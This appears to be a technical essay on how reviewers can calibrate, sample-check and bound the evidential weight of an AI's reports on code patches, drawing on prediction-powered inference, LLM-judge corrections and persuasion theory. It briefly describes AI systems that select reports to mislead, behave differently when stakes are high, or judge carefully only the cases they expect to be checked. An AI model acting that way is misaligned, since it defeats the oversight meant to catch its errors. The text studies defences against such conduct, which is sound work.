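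A record can also show that a report is evidence for something other than its literal meaning. In a study of cartridge cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 11 of 1,090 pairs fired from the same gun and 735 of 2,180 pairs from different guns of the same model. Those rates make the answer evidence against a shared source, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/33, even though it sounds neutral. An AI's "unable to determine" could be just as informative about a patch.

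Lund and Iyer reject the idea that a method becomes "validated" after some number of tests, so that recipients can then adopt its opinions as their own. Each extra test only narrows the uncertainty a little. They also assume in their calculations that the test cases resemble the present one, and they leave the recipient to judge whether that is so. If the reviewer's record covers web applications and the next patch is for a medical device, the recipient can't tell from the record alone how much of it applies.

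### A guarantee whatever the AI does

A reviewer with no record of outcomes yet can start with a *Bayesian mixture* of two rules, one that ignores the reports and one that applies them. The mixture limits the loss from a bad choice between the two.

The reviewer starts with a weight of 1/2 on each rule and uses the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, the reviewer multiplies each rule's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. On the first patch with a warning and a report of 4, applying the reports gives a 75% probability of a flaw and the other rule gives 43%, so the reviewer's probability is 59%. If the patch has a flaw, the weight on applying the reports rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.43) = 64%. If it is sound, the weight falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.57) = 30%.

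Let Pₜ be the product of the probabilities that the ignoring rule gave to the first t outcomes, and Qₜ the same product for the applying rule. The weights after t cases are in the proportion Pₜ : Qₜ, so the mixture gives the next outcome the probability

(Pₜ₊₁ + Qₜ₊₁) / (Pₜ + Qₜ)

When one multiplies these probabilities over T cases, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The starting products are both 1, so what remains is (P_T + Q_T)/2. This is at least half of the larger product. The total logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the product, and so

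mixture's total score ≤ better rule's total score + ln 2

Lower scores are better, and the reviewer's total score is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than the better rule's, however many patches there are. The proof uses only arithmetic, with no assumptions about independence, honesty or where the reports came from, so the bound holds even if someone chose every report to do harm.

A wary reviewer can start by giving a weight of 0.9 to the rule that ignores the AI. The reviewer's total log loss can then exceed that rule's by at most −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, but may exceed the other rule's by up to −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3.

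The guarantee is useful only if at least one rule in the mixture scores well. On the 60 patches with a warning and a report of 4, ignoring the AI gives a total score of 43.9 and applying its reports gives 43.6, so a mixture of the two can gain little. A third rule, which applies the square root of each ratio, does better, at 40.4. A mixture of the three rules with equal weights scores at most ln 3 = 1.1 worse than the best of them, so it would score 41.5 or better. This bound grows slowly as rules are added. With a hundred rules, each using a different coefficient, the mixture's total score is at most ln 100 = 4.6 worse than that of the best rule.

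Dawid and Vovk describe a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a forecaster at odds the forecaster considers fair. The gambler's money grows by a ratio of the form Q_T/P_T, which is unlikely ever to become large if the forecaster's probabilities are right. Betting on the square-root rule against the reviewer's constant 43% would turn £1 into about £35 over the 60 patches. Betting on the face-value rule would turn it into only £1.36, which is no reason to prefer that rule to ignoring the AI.

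None of this protects the reviewer on a particular patch. Suppose a good record has raised the weight on applying the reports to 99%, and the AI then wrongly reports 1,000 for a sound patch with a warning. The mixture gives "no flaw" a probability of 0.7%, whereas the reviewer alone would have said 57%. The logarithmic score for that patch is 4.4 worse than if the reviewer had ignored the AI. The bound still holds because using the mixture on earlier patches had improved the score by about 3.9, so the total is only about 0.5 worse than if the reviewer had always ignored the AI. But one wrong report can still undo the gains from many earlier patches, and a good total score does not make up for that error if the patch matters more than the others.

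The derivation also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. If a fixed delay leaves k earlier patches without outcomes at each forecast, the reviewer can rotate among k + 1 separate mixtures, each of which may lose up to 0.69.

### Reports as bets

The mixture works like a betting market. Each rule is a trader, its weight is its share of the money, and the reviewer's probability is the price of a contract that pays 1 if the patch has a flaw. A trader who was right gains money from the others and has more influence on the next price.

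Demski uses this picture to question the usual division between predictions and evidence. In the textbook account, people make predictions, while evidence comes from the world and is certain once it arrives. In a market, a trade can be both. When Alice buys a share at 43 cents, she predicts that its price will rise. Her purchase also raises the price a little, so it is evidence about whether earlier prices were too low. If Bob later pays her 60 cents for the share, his purchase is evidence for her prediction. It is also a prediction of his own, which later prices will test. Demski calls anything that can serve as both a prediction and evidence a *judgement*.

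An AI's report fits this description well, because it changes the reviewer's probability now as evidence and the reviewer can score it later as a prediction. The reviewer can score it without being certain whether the patch is flawed. If a senior engineer studies the patch and judges that a flaw is 90% likely, an AI whose report raised the reviewer's probability from 43% to 75% looks better than one whose report lowered it, even though the engineer could also be wrong.

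Even the official who settles the bets can be seen as a trader with unlimited money. Once someone demonstrates the flaw, this trader buys every share offered below $1, so the price rises to $1 and stays there. A trader who has less money, or who stops buying at 80 cents, provides the softer kind of evidence that virtual evidence represents.

*Logical induction* is a formal theory of such a market, with daily prices for claims, including mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its traders can be any strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently, and the prices must be set so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Calibration is one of many good properties that follow from this requirement. If claims priced at 90% kept coming true only 80% of the time, a trader could use a simple recalibration rule, selling these claims at 90%,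 to make unlimited profits. The prices therefore can't stay miscalibrated in this way.

These guarantees are about the long run, so a reviewer can't use them to work out how many patches it will take. Demski acknowledges having no practical, easily explained version of the method.

Demski leaves open which traders can safely have unlimited money. In logical induction, the process that announces proofs can, because it moves a price only to 0 or 1 and never reverses itself, so it only transfers money from the losers to the winners. A trader with unlimited money that can reverse its trades is dangerous. If an AI with unlimited money buys at 80 cents today and sells at 20 cents tomorrow, anyone who trades against it gains 60 cents a share on as many shares as they like. The market then rewards traders for predicting the AI's next opinion rather than for being right about the patch.

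Demski suggests that a trader with a fixed and modest rule, such as never letting the price of some claim fall below 5%, might safely have unlimited money. But that trader could not share a market with the process that announces proofs, since that process may refute the claim and send its price to 0. A general answer would need a new definition of exploiting a trader, because the one in logical induction is too strict for this purpose, and Demski does not have a replacement. For a verifier, unlimited money corresponds to accepting a report regardless of other evidence. Until someone solves the problem, the cautious policy is to accept only established outcomes in this way, and to let every AI report gain or lose influence.

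### When the record gives little guidance

All the repairs need outcomes, but the outcomes of some questions are never known. Turing's test, for example, needs patches known to be sound, and perhaps nobody will ever prove that a patch has no flaw. A record that covers only some report values can be worse than a small one. If the reviewer inspects only patches on which the AI reports 4, they will find 40 flaws in 80 patches and never learn that 160 flawed patches got a report of 0.84. Checking a random sample of patches avoids this bias. Substituting another AI's opinion for the true outcome does not avoid bias, because a mistake that both AIs make would count as a success.

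Estimating the coefficient c precisely takes many cases. With the 1,000 patches in the table, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 patches in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the reviewer could not tell from the record whether to trust the AI fully or ignore it. For short records, the study of the Nasdaq-100 suggests only shifting all of a forecaster's log-odds by the same amount, so that their average matches the log-odds of the long-run base rate. This corrects reports that are generally too alarmist or too relaxed, and it doesn't require knowing the outcome of any case the AI reported on.

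A new version of the model may make much of the record irrelevant. The reviewer can prepare for this by adding rules to the mixture such as "apply the reports up to patch 400 and ignore them afterwards", with one rule for every possible switching point in each direction. For 1,000 patches there are about 2,000 such rules, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most ln 2,000 = 7.6. But the mixture can shift its weight only after the new version has made some serious mistakes. If the developer announces the change, the reviewer should reset the weights to their starting values at once.

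The record helps least with an AI that behaves differently when the stakes are high. If the AI can tell minor patches from critical ones, a thousand good reports on minor patches are weak evidence about its report on a patch that controls access to a payment system. The reviewer could treat critical patches as a separate group, but if only 1% of patches are critical, a record of 1,000 patches gives the reviewer just ten to learn from.

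## Correcting many AI judgements with a random sample of checks

A record of old cases can mislead a reviewer when the new patches differ from the old ones. A reviewer who wants to know how many patches in a batch have a flaw can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the batch by hand. These checks are enough to give an estimate. The AI's judgements on the whole batch can make that estimate more precise and, if used correctly, can't bias it, however inaccurate they are.

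*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this approach its current name and extended it to many kinds of statistics. They note that, for a simple average, it is the "difference estimator" of survey statistics.

### How the correction works

The reviewer averages the AI's scores over the whole batch, then adds the average error found in the checked sample:

estimate = average score in the batch + average of (truth − score) in the sample

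Suppose the AI flags 1,200 of 10,000 patches, or 12%. The reviewer draws 200 at random and checks them:

| | Flagged by the AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Sound | 2 | 168 | 170 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

If a flaw or a flag counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the error is +1 for each of the ten flaws the AI missed and −1 for each of the two patches it wrongly flagged. The average error is 8/200, or four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%.

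To see why this is unbiased, let A be the AI's average score over the batch and T the true share of flawed patches. Every patch is equally likely to be in the sample, so the average error in the sample has an expected value of T − A, the average error in the batch. Therefore

expected estimate = A + (T − A) = T

The proof assumes nothing about how the AI works, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the AI flagged every patch, or exactly the wrong ones. But the scores have to be fixed without using the checks, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses. If the reviewer shows the AI the 200 answers and it changes its scores to match, the errors in the sample disappear while those in the other 9,800 patches remain. Rewording the AI's instructions after looking at its mistakes has a similar but milder effect, so the reviewer should use separate patches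 for that.

With n checks and a batch of N, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( Var(truth − score)/n + Var(score)/N )

Here the variances are 0.0584 and 0.1056, and the margin is 3.4 points. The second term under the root allows for the batch being a sample from a longer stream of patches, and adds almost nothing here. The checks alone give an estimate of 15%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.1275/200) = 4.9 points. Without the AI, the reviewer would need about 420 checks to get a 3.4-point margin.

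### Falling back on the checks

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the AI had flagged 12% of patches at random, its errors would vary more than the truth does, and the margin would be 6.7 points. The reviewer would do better to ignore the AI. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the AI's scores a weight λ:

estimate = share flawed in the sample + λ × (average score in the batch − average score in the sample)

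With λ = 1 this is the original method, 15% + (12% − 11%) = 16%, and with λ = 0 it uses only the checks. When the batch is much larger than the sample, the variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(truth, score) / Var(score)

For the 200 checks, λ is 0.0835/0.0979 = 0.85, which gives an estimate of 15.9% and a margin of 3.3 points. If the AI flags patches at random, the covariance is close to zero and the estimate is close to the one from the checks alone.

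When the scores are simple flags, the tuned estimate is also easier to describe. In the sample, 20 of the 22 flagged patches and 10 of the 178 unflagged ones were flawed. Applying these shares to the 1,200 flagged and 8,800 unflagged patches in the batch gives about 1,091 + 494 = 1,585 flawed patches, again 15.9%.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intervals in *PPI++*, which that paper says "always improve" on those from the checks alone, are guaranteed to do so only for large samples. The reviewer has to estimate λ from the same few checks, and errors in λ add to the error of the result. For normally distributed data and a very large batch, tuning λ helps only if the correlation between score and truth is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checks. This threshold is 0.07 with 200 checks, which almost any useful AI would exceed, but 0.24 with 20. Choosing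 λ and calculating the margin from the same checks also tends to make the margin too small. A remedy is to split the checks in two, use each half to choose λ for the other, and average the two estimates.

### Language models as judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers and report the share it marks as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time then scores 60%, and one right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's errors shrink the measured gap between the models from 40 percentage points to 24.

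*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can reverse a ranking of models when questions have two possible answers. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge would, and also some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

Corrections have worked well in recent tests. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared translation systems using human and automatic scores. The 95% intervals based only on a language-model judge's scores contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

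The correction is still needed when AI judges agree closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies comparing groups that did not really differ. For ratings on a scale, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was around 0.8 to 0.9 on common measures, which is usually described as almost perfect. This is probably because a small consistent bias looks like a clear result when the judge makes little random error.

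Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. It uses the judge's error rates:

estimate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 200 checks, the AI flagged 20 of 30 flawed patches and 2 of 170 sound ones, so the estimate is (0.120 − 0.012)/(0.667 − 0.012) = 16.5%. Its margin is about 4.8 points, barely narrower than with the checks alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

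The older method, the Rogan–Gladen formula, is useful when the checks come from somewhere else. Suppose the reviewer has 100 flawed and 100 sound patches from another project, and the AI flags 67 of the flawed patches and one of the sound ones. The average error in this sample is (33 − 1)/200 = 16 points, so prediction-powered inference would give 12% + 16% = 28%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 17% because it doesn't depend on how common flaws are in the checked set, but it assumes that the AI detects flaws equally well in both projects.

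The assumption that a judge has the same error rates for every model can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example with biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 model was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49, because the judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

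The tuned method, with separate checks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. The four results are not independent, so one unlucky draw of questions might explain the misses. They are still a reason to be cautious about relying on a correction when the judge is this poor.

### How many checks an AI can replace

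The value of the AI's scores depends on ρ, their correlation with the truth. With the best λ, n checks are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

checks without the AI. In the example ρ² is 0.56, so 200 checks are worth about 440. Scoring more patches adds little, because even with an unlimited batch the gain can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), or 2.3. Arawjo's simulations suggest that an AI is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each check worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the trouble. The sign of ρ doesn't matter, so even a judge whose scores tend to be wrong can save checks.

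Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can help when evaluating strong models. Suppose a language model wrote the patches, and the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the patches are sound. Then ρ² is at most 1/2, and no unbiased method can use the verdicts to save more than half of the checks needed for a given precision.

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. The judge's mistakes are its false alarms plus the flaws it misses. The model's mistakes are the flaws the judge catches plus those it misses. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, its false alarms must be at least as numerous as the flaws it catches, so at most half of its flags are right. Let r be the share of patches with a flaw and g the share flagged. Then

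ρ² = (share of flags that are right − r)/(1 − r) × (share of flaws flagged − g)/(1 − g)

For a judge that does better than random flagging, the first factor is at most 1/2 and the second is at most 1. The requirement that the judge be right at least half the time excludes judges that are informative only because they are nearly always wrong.

The theorem applies when the verdicts are yes-or-no, the checks are drawn uniformly at random, and the features of individual cases are not used. Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for the tuned method when judges give probabilities, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy. In their tests with models from 2024, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the checks only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

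The limit is higher if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, it can multiply the value of the checks by at most 2/ε. In the example, the AI judge is wrong about 6% of patches and 15% of patches have a flaw, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is 5, compared with an actual gain of 2.2.

Choosing the sample well can give most of the gain without any correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted cases into ten bands by AI score, checked the same proportion of each band, and averaged the human results, weighting each band by its size. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. The reviewer could likewise check 24 flagged and 176 unflagged patches and expect the same 3.3-point margin as with the tuned method.

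Checking more cases in the bands where outcomes vary most can help further, but it sometimes increased the error because the human results varied a lot even where the AI's scores were confident. Liu and colleagues also used a first round of checks to decide where to make the rest. This reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the usual 95% intervals, calculated from both rounds together, contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

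### Auditing a single document

An AI-written report may contain dozens of claims, of which a reader has time to check only a few. If the document has n claims, f of them false, and the reader checks b at random, the probability that all the checked claims are true is

P(pass) = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a check of five. The two false claims both escape the check with probability (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%.

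A document with no false claims always passes, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1/0.76 = 1.3. Someone who gave the document a 50% chance of being free of errors, and otherwise expected two, should move only to 57%. Longer documents make this worse:

| Claims, two of them false | Passes a check of five | Probability of no errors after a pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
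| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Adding true claims to a document therefore makes it more likely to pass, but makes a pass less informative. The number of checks has to grow roughly in proportion to the document's length to give the same assurance. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the formula on documents assembled from claims with known labels, which tests the arithmetic but not how errors occur in real AI writing.

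How sure a reader needs to be depends on the stakes. Relying on a document is worthwhile when the probability that it is good is at least L/(V + L), where L is the loss from relying on a faulty document and V is the gain from relying on a good one. If the loss is four times the gain, this threshold is 80%, and reaching it takes 20 checks for a document of 40 claims.

These probabilities depend on the starting 50% and on the assumption that a bad document has exactly two false claims. A pass is better evidence against widespread error, since a document with ten false claims among 40 would pass only 22% of the time. Without these assumptions, a pass rules out only 18 or more false claims at the usual 95% level, because a document with 18 would pass 4% of the time and one with 17 would pass 5.1% of the time.

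### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee comes from selecting the checks at random, which Arawjo calls "not optional". Suppose the reviewer instead checks 200 flagged patches because those seem most urgent. About 182 have a flaw and 18 don't, so the average error is −9 points and the "corrected" estimate is 12% − 9% = 3%. The checks never reached the unflagged patches, where the AI misses flaws. A reviewer may check flagged patches more often than others, but must then weight the results by each group's share of the batch. An AI that could tell which patches would be checked might also judge only those carefully.

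Decisions made during checking can cause subtler problems. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the choice of what to check doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer versions drop that assumption. According to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), an ordinary interval is valid only if the number of checks is fixed in advance. A reviewer who keeps checking until the interval excludes 15% will reach false conclusions more than 5% of the time.

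A sample with no errors is also misleading. If the AI had been right on all 200 patches, the formula would give a margin of only 0.6 points, although an AI that is wrong about 1.5% of patches has a 5% chance of making no errors in a sample that size. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary checks, one with an error in each direction, so that the calculation allows for mistakes the sample missed, and recommends at least 30 real checks for each group being compared.

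Errors in the checks themselves are harder to detect. If 20% of patches are flawed but the reviewer catches only 80% of the flawed ones, the estimate will settle at 16%, and further checks will only narrow the interval around that wrong number. Lee and colleagues treat human judgements as the truth, and Gao and colleagues leave out disagreement between annotators, so neither method corrects for this. In the document audit, a reader who recognises only 80% of false claims would pass the document with two false claims 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a reader who recognises them all.

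The checks imply that about 500 of the 8,800 unflagged patches have a flaw, but even a perfect estimate for the batch wouldn't show which ones. A reviewer of an unflagged patch could start from the 5.6% flaw rate found in that group, but would still have to adjust it for other evidence, such as a warning from the scanning tool.

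## Reports chosen to mislead

Checking a random sample protects an estimate for a whole batch even if the AI is dishonest. But a reviewer judging a single patch still depends on the AI's reports about it. The AI, or whoever passes its reports on, may select them to steer the reviewer toward a particular conclusion, which can badly mislead the reviewer even if every report is true.

### Correct ratios, selectively reported

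Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but can leave facts out. They point out that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. The buyer can't inspect the box to find out what the arguer left out.

A small example shows how much such omissions can matter. Suppose an AI runs four tests on every patch and reports only the suspicious results. Each test gives a suspicious result for two thirds of flawed patches and one third of sound ones, so a suspicious result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a clean one has 1/2. Given whether the patch is flawed, the test results are independent of each other and of the scanning tool's warning. The reviewer starts at 43%, as before.

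| Ratios of 2 reported | Share of sound patches | Probability at face value | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 43% | 4% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% | 43% |
| 3 | 10% | 86% | 75% |
| 4 | 1% | 92% | 92% |

If the AI reports two ratios of 2, it has withheld two clean results, and the four ratios multiply to 1. A reviewer who knows the AI's policy loses no information, because they can infer every result that matters from the number of reports. Their average Brier score is 0.162. A reviewer who takes the reports at face value scores 0.265, worse than the 0.245 they would get by ignoring the AI.

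If the reviewer takes the reports at face value, they can only raise the probability of a flaw. That probability averages 71% over all patches with a warning, although only 43% of them have a flaw. The reviewer can detect this upward drift before learning which patches have flaws. The drift gets worse with more tests. If the AI ran 20, a typical sound patch would produce about seven suspicious results, and seven likelihood ratios of 2 would raise the reviewer's probability of a flaw from 43% to 99%.

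This kind of selection can happen without bad intent. A reviewer requests it by asking an AI for reasons to think that a patch has a flaw.

### Persuading someone who knows the policy

A reviewer who knows the policy avoids this error, but a sender can still influence what the reviewer does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must by law report the result fully and honestly.

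The prosecutor's best choice is a test that gives "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. A result of "guilty" then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, just enough for a conviction. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| What the judge receives | Guilty, convicted | Innocent, convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
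| The prosecutor's test, with its design known | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| "Guilty" every time, taken as a ratio of 7/3 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

With the prosecutor's test, the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The judge's probability of guilt averages 30%, because it is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. The prosecutor can't change that average, but can choose how to spread the probabilities around it. The prosecutor loses no convictions when a result clears a defendant, because the judge would have acquitted that defendant without the test.

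The judge gets 70 verdicts right with or without this test. More generally, a receiver who has the right prior and knows the reporting policy can't expect to do worse with a report than without one, because they can always ignore it.

The last row of the table shows what can happen without that knowledge. If the judge doesn't see which test the prosecutor chose and treats every "guilty" as worth 7/3, the prosecutor can choose a test that gives "guilty" for everyone and honestly report each result. The judge then convicts all 100 defendants and gets only 30 verdicts right. Kamenica (2019), a review of later work on persuasion, describes the subject of that work as decision makers who "understand how information is generated", but a verifier usually doesn't know how an unexplained AI report was produced.

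### What silence reveals

A receiver may be able to work out what a sender is hiding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a higher price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

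This argument requires that buyers can verify the seller's statements at no cost and know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derives full disclosure in a similar model and points out that the buyer must also, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In the example of the four tests, the reviewer could interpret silence correctly only because they knew that the AI always ran all four.

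If the seller may have nothing to report, silence is much weaker evidence. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows that the quality is low stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish that seller from one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose the AI has only one of the four tests and runs it on half of the patches, chosen at random. If it always ran the test, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Because it runs the test on only half, it is silent about 2/3 of flawed patches and 5/6 of sound ones, which gives silence a ratio of 4/5.

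Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k pieces of information. The seller reports the k most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of these. A reviewer who asks an AI for "the four main reasons for concern" is in the same position. Suppose the AI runs 20 tests of the same kind and reports four suspicious results, each twice as likely for a flawed patch as for a sound one. It could find four such results for almost every flawed patch, but also for 94% of sound ones. Multiplying the four ratios of 2 gives 16, but the four reports have a combined ratio of only 1.06.

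People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A reviewer can avoid relying on this inference by fixing the list of tests in advance and requiring a result for each, though this works only if the AI reports the results truthfully.

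### Allowing for a share of bad reports

A verifier who doesn't trust the AI to be truthful can instead allow for some chance that its report is worthless. Suppose a share ε of reports may come from a source that would say the same thing regardless of the truth. The other reports are honest, and an honest AI makes this particular report with probability a if there is a flaw and b if there is not. The verifier doesn't know what the bad source says, so the cautious assumption is that it always makes this very report. The likelihood ratio is then

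((1 − ε)a + ε) / ((1 − ε)b + ε)

The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below ε, so under this assumption no report can have a likelihood ratio above 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 10, even for a report that an honest AI would never make about a sound patch. For a report with honest probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.46/0.19 = 2.4, and the reviewer's probability rises from 43% to 64% instead of 75%.

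| ε | Limit for any report | Report of 4 (0.4 and 0.1) | Report of 200 (0.2 and 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The strong report loses far more than the weak one because an honest AI seldom makes it about a sound patch, so the bad source soon accounts for most strong reports about sound patches. The calculation needs both of the honest AI's probabilities, which can't be recovered from a reported ratio. Under the same assumption, a verifier who knows only the ratio r still knows that the report is worth at most r/(1 + ε(r − 1)), which is 3.1 for r = 4 and ε = 0.1.

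*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a case that reaches the limit exactly. A country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With probability 1/3, the leader can secretly decide what the report says, and then always chooses "good". Otherwise the bank reports the truth. A report of "good" has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the firm's belief that the economy is good from 50% to 75%, just enough for a large investment. If the leader were any more likely to interfere, no report could persuade the firm to invest that much.

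In this example, the firm does better when it cannot fully trust the bank to carry out the report as commissioned. If it could, the leader would commission a vague report that left the firm no better off than with no report. With a 1/3 chance of interference, only a fully revealing report is convincing enough, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

The limit of 1/ε depends on what the verifier assumes about the bad source. If the verifier assumes that the source makes this particular report only 1% of the time, a report of 4 is still worth almost 4. If it assumes that the source knows the truth and makes the report only about sound patches, the same report is worth 1.9, and a weaker one could become evidence against a flaw.

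The combined value of several reports also depends on whether they go bad separately or together. Suppose three conditionally independent findings each lead to a report of 4. If each report has its own 10% chance of coming from the bad source, together they are worth 2.4³ ≈ 14. If there is a single 10% chance that the whole AI is bad, they are worth only 1.6, less than one report alone, because an honest AI would report 4 all three times for only 6.4% of flawed patches, while the bad source would always do so. Asking the same AI again therefore doesn't get around the limit.

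The reports don't determine ε, so someone has to choose it. The developer may know most about the AI, but has an interest in quoting a low figure. Supporting a low ε from past reports takes many cases. For example, 300 resolved cases without a bad report rule out an ε above 1% at the usual 95% level, and only if bad reports were as likely in those cases as in the present one. The choice probably belongs to whoever bears the consequences of a wrong decision. They can also work backwards from the confidence they need. To get from 43% to 90%, the reviewer needs a ratio of 12, which no report can provide unless ε is below about 8%. The mixture of rules that limits a reviewer's total loss doesn't require ε, but it protects the reviewer only over a long series of cases with known outcomes.

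### Checks that don't depend on honesty

For some claims, the verifier can do better by asking for something they can check. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who chooses what to check. A false claim must pass the checks with probability at most q, whatever the prover says.

For example, an AI may claim that the large matrix C is the product of A and B. The reviewer picks a random column vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2.

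*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses such checks to accept or reject a claim. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q. The verifier rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ. With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the evidence must reach 100. Six passes give 64 and seven give 128, so the verifier accepts after the seventh pass.

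If the claim is false and the evidence stands at M, its average after the next check is at most

q × M/q + (1 − q) × 0 = M

The evidence is therefore an e-value, so it reaches 1/δ for at most a fraction δ of false claims. The proof assumes only that the limit q holds at every stage, whatever happened before, so the result holds even if the AI is dishonest or the checks are dependent.

This limits the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, but the share of accepted claims that are false can be much higher. If only one claim in 100 is true, a 1% error rate could mean that half of the accepted claims are false. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) explains that the verifier also needs to know how often true claims pass in order to update the odds. If true claims always pass, seven passes have a likelihood ratio of at least 128.

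People also make mistakes when they check. If they carry out a check correctly with probability at least c, Zhang and colleagues replace q with

1 − c(1 − q)

This treats every botched check as one that a false claim passes. With c = 0.9, the 0.5 becomes 0.55 and the verifier needs eight passes. Each extra check also raises the chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. Even if the AI always answers adequately, the theory guarantees only a 43% chance that a true claim passes all eight checks.

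Splitting one large check into several small ones can still be worthwhile. In an example with assumed error rates, Zhang and colleagues compare five random checks of a matrix product with a full multiplication by hand that takes the same total effort. The small checks accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. The full multiplication is exact in principle, but a person doing it could make mistakes and accept 6.2% of false claims.

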